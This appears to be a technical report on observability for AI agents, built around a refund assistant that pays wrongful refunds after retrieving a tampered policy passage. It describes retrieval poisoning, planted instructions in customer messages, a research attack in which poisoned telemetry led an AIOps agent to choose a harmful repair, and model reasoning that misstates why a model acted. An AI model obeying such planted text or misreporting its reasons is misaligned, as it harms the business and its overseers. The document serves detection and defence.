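├── tools/call get_order  (MCP client)                  0.4 s   OK
│   │   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  = {"order": "A-3391"}
│   └── tools/call get_order  (MCP server)              0.3 s   OK
│           gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"item": "headphones",
│                                      "opened": true, "paid": 40.00}
│
├── chat model-a                                        1.5 s   OK
│       gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
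│
├── check_permission pay_refund                         0.1 s   OK
│       shop.rule                   = no-approval-up-to-100
│       shop.decision               = permit
│
├── tools/call pay_refund  (MCP client)                 0.9 s   OK
│   │   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  = {"order": "A-3391",
│   │                                  "amount": 40.00}
│   └── tools/call pay_refund  (MCP server)             0.8 s   OK
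│           gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"status": "accepted",
│                                      "payment": "pay-8817"}
│
└── chat model-a                                        1.4 s   OK
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
        shop.output.id              = msg-90311

Added later
    next day    ledger entry: pay-8817, 40.00 USD, settled
    day 7       gen_ai.evaluation.score.label = ineligible
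```

Every step succeeded, the permission check correctly allowed a $40 payment, and the order lookup returned accurate information. The useful clue is the passage's hash, which differs from the hash of the same passage in the retailer's separate copy of the policy. An investigator can find the other affected runs by searching for the hash recorded in this one.

The ledger entry arrives the day after the run ends, when the span has already closed, so a daily job has to match the entry to the run, in this case by payment identifier. The same job can list ledger entries that match no run and runs whose payment never settled. Either list may reveal a fault that would not show in the trace or the ledger alone.

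### Carrying identifiers from step to step

The spans form a tree because each one contains the trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent span. Within one program, the tracing library usually passes these along automatically. When the work moves to another program, the caller has to send the identifiers with the request. The common format is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that puts the trace identifier, the parent span identifier and a sampling flag into a header called "traceparent".

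Tool servers are a common place for a trace to split. Greptime describes how an agent could produce one trace and an MCP server another, with nothing connecting them. If both sides support Trace Context, the server's span appears under the agent's span, as in the tree above. A local tool server may communicate through a pipe, which has no web headers, so the caller has to put the identifiers in the message.

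Suppose the refund assistant places payments in a queue and another program processes them an hour later. Unless the queued message includes the trace identifiers, the payment will start a new trace with no apparent cause. If the program processes 50 payments as a batch, the span for that batch cannot have all 50 as parents, because a span can have only one. OpenTelemetry therefore provides links, which connect one span to spans in other traces.

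Each trace needs a conversation identifier, because many applications start a new trace each time the customer writes. The assistant might retrieve the altered policy on Monday, ask for a photo of the headphones, and pay on Tuesday when the photo arrives. Tuesday's trace would contain the payment but not the retrieval, and an investigator could use the conversation identifier to find Monday's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for this identifier only "when available", and the companion page on model calls explains that developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have to add it.

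Outside companies often discard trace headers, but a payment provider will usually store a reference that the retailer supplies, which can be the run's identifier.

When identifiers are missing, engineers have to match records by time. OpenTelemetry's *Zero-code trace-log correlation with OBI* (2026) describes an engineer who searches the logs by timestamp "and hope[s]". The refund assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, so about 14 start in a one-minute window. The amount and the customer's name might narrow the choice for one refund, but matching all 1,050 this way would take days and leave some matches in doubt.

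### Where to place the instrumentation

Instrumentation is the code that produces telemetry. An operator can put it in the application, at a gateway or in the operating system, and some model providers now also produce traces on their side.

| Place | What it can record well | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Prompt version, document hashes, principals, policy decisions | Steps that nobody instrumented |
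| Gateway | Model traffic from every application that uses it | Retrieval and tools inside the application; traffic that bypasses it |
| Operating system | Network connections, processes and files, including undeclared ones | The business meaning of a step |
| Model provider | Model calls, and agents that the provider runs | The operator's own systems and the final effect |

Only the application has direct access to most of the fields an investigator needs. Some of the instrumentation to record them is easy to add. Greptime shows that one line of code can add spans to calls made through OpenAI's Python library. Agent frameworks take more effort. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), developers have to find suitable places in the framework, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain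 it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

A gateway is a server that passes requests from applications to models, and sometimes to tools. It suits an organisation with many AI applications, since one installation covers them all. A gateway can record the full prompt, including the text of the altered policy, but it can't record which document the text came from unless the application sends that information.

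Operating-system instrumentation works from outside the application. On Linux it commonly uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the operating system to observe an application's calls for networking, files and processes. Model traffic is encrypted by the time it reaches the network, so the instrumentation reads it one step earlier, at the library that encrypts it, as TechTarget's *Zero-code Kubernetes observability with eBPF demo* explains.

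AgentSight, a research system from 2025, applied this method to AI agents. It matched the text passing between an agent and its model with the processes the agent started and the files it touched, so an engineer could compare what the agent wrote with what it did on the machine. OpenTelemetry has since developed a general tool of this kind from code that Grafana donated in mid-2025, and announced version 1.0.0 on 30 October (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The tool can trace calls to OpenAI's models and MCP messages on both the client and the server, and it can add trace identifiers to logs that an application already writes, all without changes to the application's source code.

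According to OpenTelemetry, the tool cannot derive application-specific attributes or business events, so it could record a call to the payment provider but not the prompt version or the reason for the refund. It also runs with high privileges and can read traffic before encryption, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. The operator should protect it at least as carefully as the application.

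An operating-system record helps investigations mainly because it is independent of the application. An application's trace comes from software that may itself be faulty or under attack, and a step that developers forgot to instrument leaves no span. The operating-system record would still contain a connection to an unexpected address. For the refund assistant, the best combination is probably detailed instrumentation in the application and a record of network connections kept outside it.

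Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that sends OpenTelemetry traces to customers' own tools. This could save work for operators whose agents run on Anthropic's servers, but the retailer would still have to record its permission checks and match each payment to the ledger.

### Which runs to keep in full

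Full traces can be large, especially if they include text, so many operators keep only a sample, but a random sample is a poor way to find a rare problem. For simplicity, the figures below treat each conversation as one run.

A random 2% sample of the refund assistant's 20,000 daily runs contains 400 traces. The altered document reaches 200 runs, so the sample should include about 200 × 0.02 = 4 of them. It should include only about one of the 50 extra refunds. The chance that it includes none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so on roughly one day in three an investigator would have no trace of any extra refund.

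The retailer can do better by keeping the full trace of every run that ends in a payment, which is about 1,050 traces a day, or 5.25% of the total. These include all 50 extra refunds. They leave out every wrongful refusal, as well as the 140 of the 200 affected runs in which the assistant paid nothing but may have told the customer something false about the policy. Keeping a random 2% of the remaining 18,950 runs adds 379 traces a day and gives auditors some of these missing cases to examine.

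| Rule | Full traces a day | Affected runs included | Extra refunds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% | 400 | About 4 | About 1 |
| Every payment | 1,050 | 60 | 50 |
| Every payment, plus 2% of the rest | About 1,429 | About 63 | 50 |

The system can apply the payment rule only if it waits until a run ends to decide whether to keep the trace, which is called tail sampling. In head sampling, it decides at the start of the run. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available at that point for a model call, including the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them can predict a refund. Tail sampling requires the system to hold all the spans until the run ends. If a conversation lasts ten minutes, the retailer would hold about 140 conversations at a time, which is easily manageable. An agent that works for days needs a different arrangement, such as saving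 its spans to cheap storage and deleting them later. If a payment can follow several turns, the rule also has to keep the earlier traces from the same conversation.

If full traces are kept only for runs that made a payment, every trace ends in a refund, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a particular document leads to one. The solution is to keep a short record of all 20,000 runs, with the identifiers, versions, document hashes and effect but no text. At two kilobytes each, the records would take up 40 megabytes a day. With them, an analyst can find that 60 of the 200 runs with the altered passage ended in a refund (30%), compared with 990 of the other 19,800 (5%). Each full trace should also include the rule that selected it, so that analysts don't mistake the payment traces for a random sample.

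### What recorded reasoning can and cannot show

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Some providers return this text, others return a summary, and others return only a count of the tokens it used. OWASP suggests logging the stated plan and reasoning, where available, and comparing them with the tool calls that follow. A mismatch is worth investigating. If the refund assistant writes that an order does not qualify for a refund and then issues one, either the model made an error or something interfered between the two steps.

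Reasoning can also help an investigator decide where to look. In the headphones run, the model might write that the returns policy covers opened items, which suggests that the retrieved passage influenced the decision. The investigator can then check the passage's hash. The reasoning itself would look sensible, because the model had no way of knowing that someone had altered the document.

The model's reasoning text is weaker evidence about why it acted. OWASP describes this text as model output, "not guaranteed internal computation", and advises investigators to reconstruct inputs, outputs and actions instead of hidden intent. A model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on its choice, or leave out one that mattered. A trace with no suspicious reasoning therefore doesn't rule out an attack or a misbehaving model.

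Anthropic's 2026 review of its cybersecurity evaluations illustrates the value and limits of recording a model's reasoning. The reasoning was a poor guide to what the models were connected to, and a network log would have been better. But only the reasoning could provide good evidence that, in four runs, the model had correctly described its target as real before continuing, which made the behaviour more serious than simple confusion.

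Those runs came from a search for incidents, so they cannot show how often stated reasoning is accurate in general. An operator can reasonably use stated reasoning to choose which runs to examine and to form a theory about the cause, but should rely on the documents, tool calls, network connections and ledger entries to establish what happened.

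## Storing the records: privacy, retention and protection from tampering

The headphones trace contains a customer's identifier, an order and a payment. If the retailer also kept the conversation, the record might include an address or a phone number, or mention an illness that led the customer to return the goods. An investigator would want that text, but a privacy officer might prefer that the retailer not store it.

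### The dispute over content

Engineers are more likely to need people's data when debugging an AI system than when repairing ordinary software. OpenObserve, an observability vendor, points out that debugging a bad answer from a model usually requires the actual prompt and output, while debugging a slow database query rarely requires reading the rows. In the refund example, an investigator could identify the altered policy from its hash. But if the model had instead acted on a customer's message saying "your manager already approved this," the only evidence would be in that message.

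Microsoft similarly argues, in its advice on responding to AI incidents, that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs leave investigators with less evidence of what appeared on a user's screen, which data the model used and how an attack worked. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2025, when its privacy controls slowed the diagnosis of a decline in the quality of its models' answers.

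One reason to keep less is that many engineers need telemetry to see whether a service is working, but few need to read customers' conversations. OpenTelemetry cites this need for different levels of access, along with storage costs and regulation, as reasons for leaving content out by default. A contract may also forbid a supplier from keeping a business customer's text. Leaving conversations out of the telemetry store also prevents anyone from stealing them from it.

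Developers have built the opt-in default into working code such as *AITelemetryHelpers.cs*, a source file from a .NET library for calling OpenAI's models, which leaves the capture of sensitive data off unless someone sets an environment variable to "true". Changing that one setting could start the collection of customers' messages, so the operator should record and review changes to it. According to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, support for the event that carries this content varies by programming language. An organisation that uses several languages may therefore have the text from some services but not others.

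The default is sensible for a library, because its developers can't know which laws and contracts bind each user. It is a poor final setting for an agent that moves money, since the operator may discover after an incident that nobody kept the evidence. Investigators usually need the text of only a few runs for a limited time, so their case doesn't justify keeping everything. Microsoft advises organisations to settle the matter before an incident, which seems right because a team can't recover text it never recorded.

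### A compromise, step by step

The retailer keeps the short, text-free record of every run, which analysts can search freely for a year. This record is still personal data because its customer identifier points to a person. The retailer also keeps every version of its prompts and policy documents, indexed by hash. These contain little or no customer data, and an investigator can use them to restore much of what the model read in any run.

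Conversation text goes to a separate encrypted store, with the key in another system, and the trace holds only a reference to the text. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Its conventions allow for a hook, which is code the operator writes to receive the text during the run and, if needed, upload it. Instrumentation should call the hook whether or not the system keeps the trace. Without further code, the retailer could therefore store the text of all 20,000 runs even though its sampling rule selects only about 1,429. To prevent this, the hook should put the text in temporary storage and, when each run ends, delete it if the rule has not selected that run. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to record the references, so the retailer has to define its own attribute.

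Operators should redact sensitive data before they store text or send it to an outside vendor. Software can find card numbers fairly reliably because they follow a fixed format, but names and medical details are harder to find. Redaction can also destroy evidence, such as the email address where a planted instruction told an agent to send documents. Replacing each address with a consistent token, such as "email-17", is better because an investigator can still see the same address recur across runs. The list that links tokens to real addresses then needs stricter protection than the redacted text.

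To read text, an investigator names the runs, gives a case number and gets approval from someone outside the investigation. Access expires after a set time, perhaps eight hours, and the system logs every conversation the investigator opens. In the refund case, a search of the short records for the altered passage's hash would return 200 runs. About 63 of them would have text, and the investigator would have no reason to open anyone else's conversation.

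The retailer must also choose when to delete the text. The choice determines how many conversations a thief could copy at any moment:

| Text that the retailer keeps | Conversations in the store |
|---|---|
| Selected runs for 30 days | About 43,000 |
| Selected runs for 150 days | About 214,000 |
| All runs for 30 days | 600,000 |
| All runs for a year | 7.3 million |

Keeping the text of runs for 30 days is probably enough if staff can suspend deletion for any run connected with a complaint or an investigation. Card disputes can arrive for up to 120 days, the longest delay in the outcome table, so keeping the text for 150 days would leave a month to investigate. But those disputes concern refusals, and the extra months would add little because the retailer keeps the text of only about 2% of runs that end without a payment. For a dispute on day 120, the investigator would still have the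 short record and the policy text, and could ask the customer for a copy of the conversation.

Some questions concern all conversations, such as what customers ask about most. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for answering such questions. A model writes a short description of each conversation, under instructions to omit identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, a model names and summarises each group, and the system discards groups with too few users or conversations. Analysts see only the remaining groups. In a test on about 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy.

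Clio's privacy protection depends partly on models following instructions to leave details out. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Enforcing the limit requires adding noise, which obscures some detail. Both methods are better at revealing broad changes than single incidents. The retailer might notice a new group of conversations about refunds for opened goods, but a successful attack on one customer would be absorbed into a larger group or fall below the minimum group size.

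### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains three logging duties for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who | Duty |
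|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control on the same terms |

None of these duties applied in October 2026. The Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, moved their dates but left the wording of the three articles unchanged. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same dates). A system already in service by its date falls under the rules only if its design changes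 significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's *Article 12* lets the provider choose most of the fields to log. It requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A provider's logs could seem to satisfy the article but lack the document hashes that an investigator needs.

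The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can often demand deletion. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum does not apply where other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes a similar exception for providers.

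The scope of that exception is unsettled. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, which could be final by the end of the year. Text that a system records automatically may count as a log, so the operator of a high-risk system should take legal advice before adopting the natural approach of keeping event records for six months or more but deleting text sooner, such as after 30 days. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the retailer has more freedom to choose its retention periods, subject to the GDPR if it serves customers in the EU.

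Operators also need a way to stop deletion. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order operators it supervises to retain data and documents. OWASP recommends preserving logs and system state whenever a team follows up on suspicious behaviour. If a nightly job deletes old text, someone on duty must know how to exempt the affected runs before the job next starts.

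### Storage that everyday accounts cannot alter

Someone who altered the refund policy would have a motive to delete the retrieval records that point to the change. An employee might want to delete records to hide a mistake. A faulty clean-up script or an agent with broad permissions could also delete them.

Write-once storage accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them until a set date. Many cloud providers offer a version in which even an administrator can't shorten the retention period. The retailer can put this storage in a separate cloud account and give the telemetry software a credential that lets it add records but not read, edit or delete them. The refund assistant's service account needs no access. The engineers who run the assistant can read the metadata through a search tool, while another team administers the storage.

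The software should send each record to storage outside the application within seconds. An attacker who takes over the application can then stop or falsify later records, but can't reach those already sent.

This protection can conflict with deletion. If the retailer locks conversation text for a year, it can't delete the text after 30 days as planned. One solution is to encrypt each conversation with its own key and keep the keys outside the locked storage. Destroying a key makes the text unreadable even though the encrypted file remains. Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence, so destroying a key outside the normal schedule should require two people and create its own log entry.

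### Hash chains and gaps

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the software computes the new hash from both:

*hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), entry(n))*

*H* is a standard hash function, such as SHA-256. The following chain covers three steps of the headphones run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
Entry 1   14:02:07   retrieved passage b81e...07
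          previous: 0000     hash: 3fa2

Entry 2   14:02:10   permission check: permit, limit 100
          previous: 3fa2     hash: 91cd

Entry 3   14:02:11   pay_refund accepted: pay-8817, 40.00
          previous: 91cd     hash: e07b
```

If someone edits entry 1 to name the correct policy passage, its hash changes, perhaps to 5d10. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3fa2, so a checking program reports the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person must also recompute entries 2 and 3, and the last hash will no longer be e07b.

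A person with full control of the log can do that recomputation in moments, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. The retailer could send the hash every hour to its auditors or to another write-once store. The copy also reveals a deletion at the end of the chain, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the two entries left after removing entry 3 still agree with each other. A valid chain that matches the copy shows that nobody has changed the entries since that copy, but a false entry written during the run would still pass every check.

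The chain should contain a hash of the conversation text instead of the text itself, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. Someone could still recover a short message by guessing it and checking each guess against the hash. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the retailer stores the value with the text and deletes both together.

Detecting missing records requires a separate check from detecting altered ones. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 bundle* documents a tool that packages logs for auditors. The tool's bundles have SHA-256 hashes, but continuity from month to month depends on an index that the operator maintains by hand. Every bundle in the index can therefore be intact even if another bundle is missing from it.

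An alert on the total number of records catches a large outage. It would probably miss the loss of the records for all 200 runs that received the altered policy, because those runs make up only 1% of a day's conversations and the daily total normally varies by more than that. The retailer can find such a gap by numbering the records in sequence and alerting on a skipped number. It can also compare conversation identifiers on the web server with those in the run records, since an attacker would have to alter both systems to hide the gap. During quiet hours, the telemetry software can send a test record every minute, so that an alert is raised if no records arrive.

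### The record as a target

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys for other systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz's researchers could also run commands in the database, so an intruder might have altered the logs as well as copied them.

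Encrypting the chat text with a separate key would have limited its exposure. Working passwords and access keys should never be in a log at all. Operators can scan records for them before storage and replace any password or key that has already been logged. They should also test whether anyone outside their network can reach the store.

An attacker may be able to put text into the record without breaking into the store. Many organisations now use AI agents to read telemetry, diagnose faults and sometimes carry out repairs, a practice called AIOps. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) describes research in which outsiders sent requests that caused errors and left misleading text in the telemetry. The agent treated the text as an explanation of the fault and chose a harmful repair, such as replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version. The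 attack required no prior knowledge of the target system.

The researchers report that cleaning the telemetry before the agent reads it reliably blocked these attacks without affecting the agent's normal work. A reader of Schneier's post doubted that the attack would work as well on commercial products, which usually process telemetry before using it. The research summary doesn't give enough information to tell whether that doubt is justified.

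The defence relies on the fact that ordinary telemetry is structured and contains little text from users. But customers' messages and fetched documents may fill much of an AI system's traces, and removing them could remove the evidence. The retailer can give its analysis tool the structured fields and withhold the free text unless a case requires it. A tool that reads the text should have no permission to change anything, and a person should approve any repair it suggests. Even then, a planted message could lead the tool to identify the wrong component as the cause, so the investigator should check its explanation against the document hashes and the payment ledger.

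## Detecting that outcomes have changed

Once the records are stored, the retailer needs a rule for deciding when an outcome has changed. On a day when the altered policy document is in the index, the ledger shows 1,050 refunds. Whether that number is unusual depends on what the retailer compares it with.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the measured normal range against which an operator compares later values. For the daily number of refunds, it can be just a mean and a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical day falls from the mean. If each of the 20,000 conversations has an independent 5% chance of ending in a refund, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is √(20,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 31.

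Real counts usually vary more than this formula predicts, because an event such as the faulty batch of kettles affects many customers at once. The retailer should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own past daily counts. The examples below still use 31, which makes the tests look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

The window is the past period used to calculate the baseline. A short window reflects the current state of the business, but a few unusual days can distort the baseline. A long window gives a steadier baseline but may include conditions that no longer hold, such as last year's product range. Four weeks is a reasonable starting point for refunds, since it includes each weekday four times.

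The day of the week matters because many businesses have a weekly pattern. Suppose there were normally 1,100 refunds on Mondays and 900 on Sundays. A single upper limit of 1,093 would then raise a false alarm on more than half of Mondays and miss 150 extra refunds on a typical Sunday. The retailer could estimate the weekly pattern from several months of data and the current level from only the last four weeks. Dividing refunds by conversations also removes the effect of a busy day, but not the effect of a change in what customers want. For example, when customers rush to return presents after Christmas, last January is a better comparison than December.

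Many monitoring tools use a rolling baseline, which moves forward each day and so can miss a slow change. Suppose the daily number of wrong refunds grows by one each day. The average of the previous 28 days lags about two weeks behind, so each day's count is only about 15 above it, or half a standard deviation. After 100 days the retailer is paying 100 extra refunds a day, worth $4,000, and each day still looks ordinary. By then, the count would be more than three standard deviations above a fixed baseline taken from a period that auditors have checked. Fixed baselines go out of date as a business grows, so the retailer could keep both kinds and require a named person to approve each change to the fixed one.

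Staff should also remove the days of a known incident from the baseline. Otherwise, if the altered policy stayed in use for 28 days, the rolling average would reach 1,050, and the day someone removed the document would look like an unexplained drop of 50 refunds.

### Testing the daily total

The usual test raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software vendor SigmaXL, gives a probability of 0.00135 that an ordinary day's count exceeds the upper limit if counts follow a normal distribution. That is one false alarm at the upper limit about every 741 days.

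Fifty extra refunds are only 1.6 standard deviations, so on a typical day the count under the altered policy stays within the limit of 1,093. Random variation would push it past the limit on about one day in twelve. The retailer would therefore take 12 days on average to detect the change and would lose about $24,000 in that time.

This test uses each day's count separately, and so ignores the fact that the count has been high all week. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up the evidence from successive days. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, from the manual of another statistics package, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

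*S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)*

Here *z(t)* is the number of standard deviations by which day *t* exceeds the mean, and *S(0)* is zero. The allowance *k* is a small amount that the test subtracts every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a month of low values can't cancel out a later rise. The test raises an alarm when *S(t)* exceeds a threshold *h*.

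*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting *k* to half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one deviation, or 31 refunds. With a threshold of 5, the first five days of the altered policy might go as follows:

| Day | Refunds | z | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,038 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1,071 | 2.29 | 2.52 |
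| 3 | 1,029 | 0.94 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 1,064 | 2.06 | 4.52 |
| 5 | 1,048 | 1.55 | 5.56, alarm |

No single day comes close to 1,093. Statisticians describe such a test by its average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. Tables from SAS show the trade-off for an allowance of 0.5:

| Threshold | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a shift of 1.5 deviations |
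|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 931 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 6.8 |

With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM test detects the retailer's slightly larger shift of 1.6 standard deviations in a little over five days on average. That is more than twice as fast as the three-deviation test here, with fewer false alarms. But the CUSUM test depends just as much on a good baseline. If the true standard deviation were 60, the same 50 refunds would be a shift of about 0.8, and the average delay would be between 10 and 17 days, according to the SAS tables.

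The formula above detects only increases. An assistant that wrongly refuses customers would lower the count, so the retailer should run a second sum for decreases. Running both reduces the average time between false alarms to 465 days.

### Testing slices

A slice is a subset of runs that share an attribute, such as one model version or one retrieved passage. The 200 conversations that received the altered passage would normally produce 10 refunds, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. They produce 60, which is about 16 standard deviations above normal. These are the same 50 extra refunds as before, but random variation in the other 19,800 conversations no longer obscures them.

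| Test | Average time to an alarm | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Daily total, three deviations | 12 days | $24,000 |
| Daily total, CUSUM | 5 days | $10,000 |
| Slice by retrieved passage | 1 day | $2,000 |

(The ledger's one-day delay adds another day's loss to each row.)

Nobody knows in advance which slice will matter, so the retailer might test every passage, model version, prompt version, country and product type each day, which could easily make 500 slices. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 500 tests would produce about 0.7 false alarms a day (500 × 0.00135).

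Small slices produce more false alarms because their counts don't closely follow a normal distribution. In a slice of 200 conversations, the exact chance of passing the upper limit on an ordinary day is about 0.27%, twice the figure for a normal distribution, so 500 such slices would produce 1.3 false alarms a day. In a slice of 20, the expected count is one refund, and four are enough to pass the limit. That happens 1.6% of the time, so 500 such slices would produce eight false alarms a day.

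An owner who receives eight false alarms a day will probably stop reading them. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan is after someone detects an anomaly, and false alarms are even less useful to a team without such a plan.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the head of payments will accept one false alarm in 100 days, each of the 500 tests can have a daily false-alarm probability of 0.00002. For a slice of 200 conversations, the exact calculation sets the alarm threshold at 26 refunds. The altered passage produces about 60, so the stricter limit does not delay its detection. A milder alteration that raised refunds in the slice from 10 to 20 would need several days of data or a CUSUM test on the slice.

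When a document changes, the changed passage gets a new hash, so its slice has no history. The retailer can compare the new slice's refund rate with the 5% rate for the previous version of the passage, or with the rate for all other conversations on the same day. The same-day comparison helps account for a seasonal rush, which affects both sides, but it can mislead when a passage covers an unusual subject. For example, customers who ask about damaged goods would deserve more refunds than average under any policy.

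Slice tests also detect only changes concentrated in one slice. An attacker who altered 50 passages and gained one extra refund a day from each would pass every slice test. The CUSUM test on the total would still detect the 50 extra refunds a day in about five days, so the retailer should run both kinds of test.

### Grading a sample of runs

The number of refunds is only a proxy for the number of wrong refunds. The operator can measure faults more directly by having a grader score a sample of runs. A grader is a person, rule or model that scores an output against a stated criterion, such as "the order met the published policy". Rules take little compute and suit exact questions, such as whether the refund exceeded the price. People are better at difficult cases but slow. Many operators therefore use a language model as the grader, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge".

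Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound runs that it passes. Suppose the retailer's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and 1% of runs are truly faulty. If it graded a whole day's runs, the result would be:

| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 594 | 774 |
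| Passed | 20 | 19,206 | 19,226 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The grader flags 3.87% of runs, nearly four times the true fault rate, and 180 of the 774 flags (23%) are correct. Sound runs are so much more common than faulty ones that wrongly flagging 3% of them produces more flags than the real faults do. In a daily random sample of 400 runs, the retailer should expect about 15 flags, of which three or four are correct.

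An operator who knows the grader's error rates can correct the total. Write *θ* for the true fault rate, *p* for the share of runs flagged, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. Flags come from faulty runs that the grader catches and from sound runs that it wrongly flags:

*p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)*

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives:

*p = (1 − Sp) + θ × (Se + Sp − 1)*

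and solving for *θ* gives:

*θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)*

For the refund assistant, this gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

In their simulations, the grader recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. It scored 1,000 answers, and people labelled a further 200 to estimate its error rates. Across 10,000 repetitions, confidence intervals built from the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time.

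When faults are rare, a small error in the grader's assumed specificity can change the corrected estimate substantially. At the retailer's assumed specificity of 97%, the estimate depends on the 0.87 percentage points by which *p* exceeds the expected rate of false flags. If the true specificity were 98%, the same *p* of 3.87% would imply a fault rate of 2.1%. Assuming 96% would give a negative rate, which an analyst would have to report as zero.

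Estimating the specificity precisely takes many human labels. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that the retailer would need about four times as many labels to estimate a 1% fault rate through this grader as it would if people graded a random sample directly. Similarly, none of the seven model graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone, though a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

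The retailer would therefore do better to have its reviewers check a random sample when estimating a rare fault rate. A model grader is still useful for finding examples of faults, since about 23 of every 100 runs it flags are faulty, compared with about one in every 100 random runs.

The grader can also reveal a change quickly. Suppose the retailer grades only the runs that end in a payment, and the same error rates and 1% fault rate apply to them. On a normal day, the grader flags about 39 of 1,000 refunds. With the altered policy in use, 60 of 1,050 refunds are wrong and the grader flags about 84. The normal daily count has a standard deviation of about 6, so the rise is more than seven standard deviations, and the retailer could see it without waiting seven days for the audit. As with the auditors, this works only if the grader reads the separate copy of the policy.

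Lee and colleagues' allocation rule suggests that people label about 14 sound runs for every faulty one with this grader, because errors on sound runs matter most. The retailer needs to get the faulty runs from audits, complaints or deliberate planting, because a set that the grader had already flagged would make its sensitivity look like 100%.

### How reliable model graders are

Several recent studies report high agreement between model graders and people. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written instructions for a skill, reports agreement among the highest. It compared two runs of its grader with human judgments on 941 decisions. Each run differed from the human on about 3.5% of them, and the two runs differed from each other on 3.3%. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare paperwork, human reviewers agreed with the model grader 93.3% of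 the time, exactly as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison covered only 60 subtasks, each with two human reviews.

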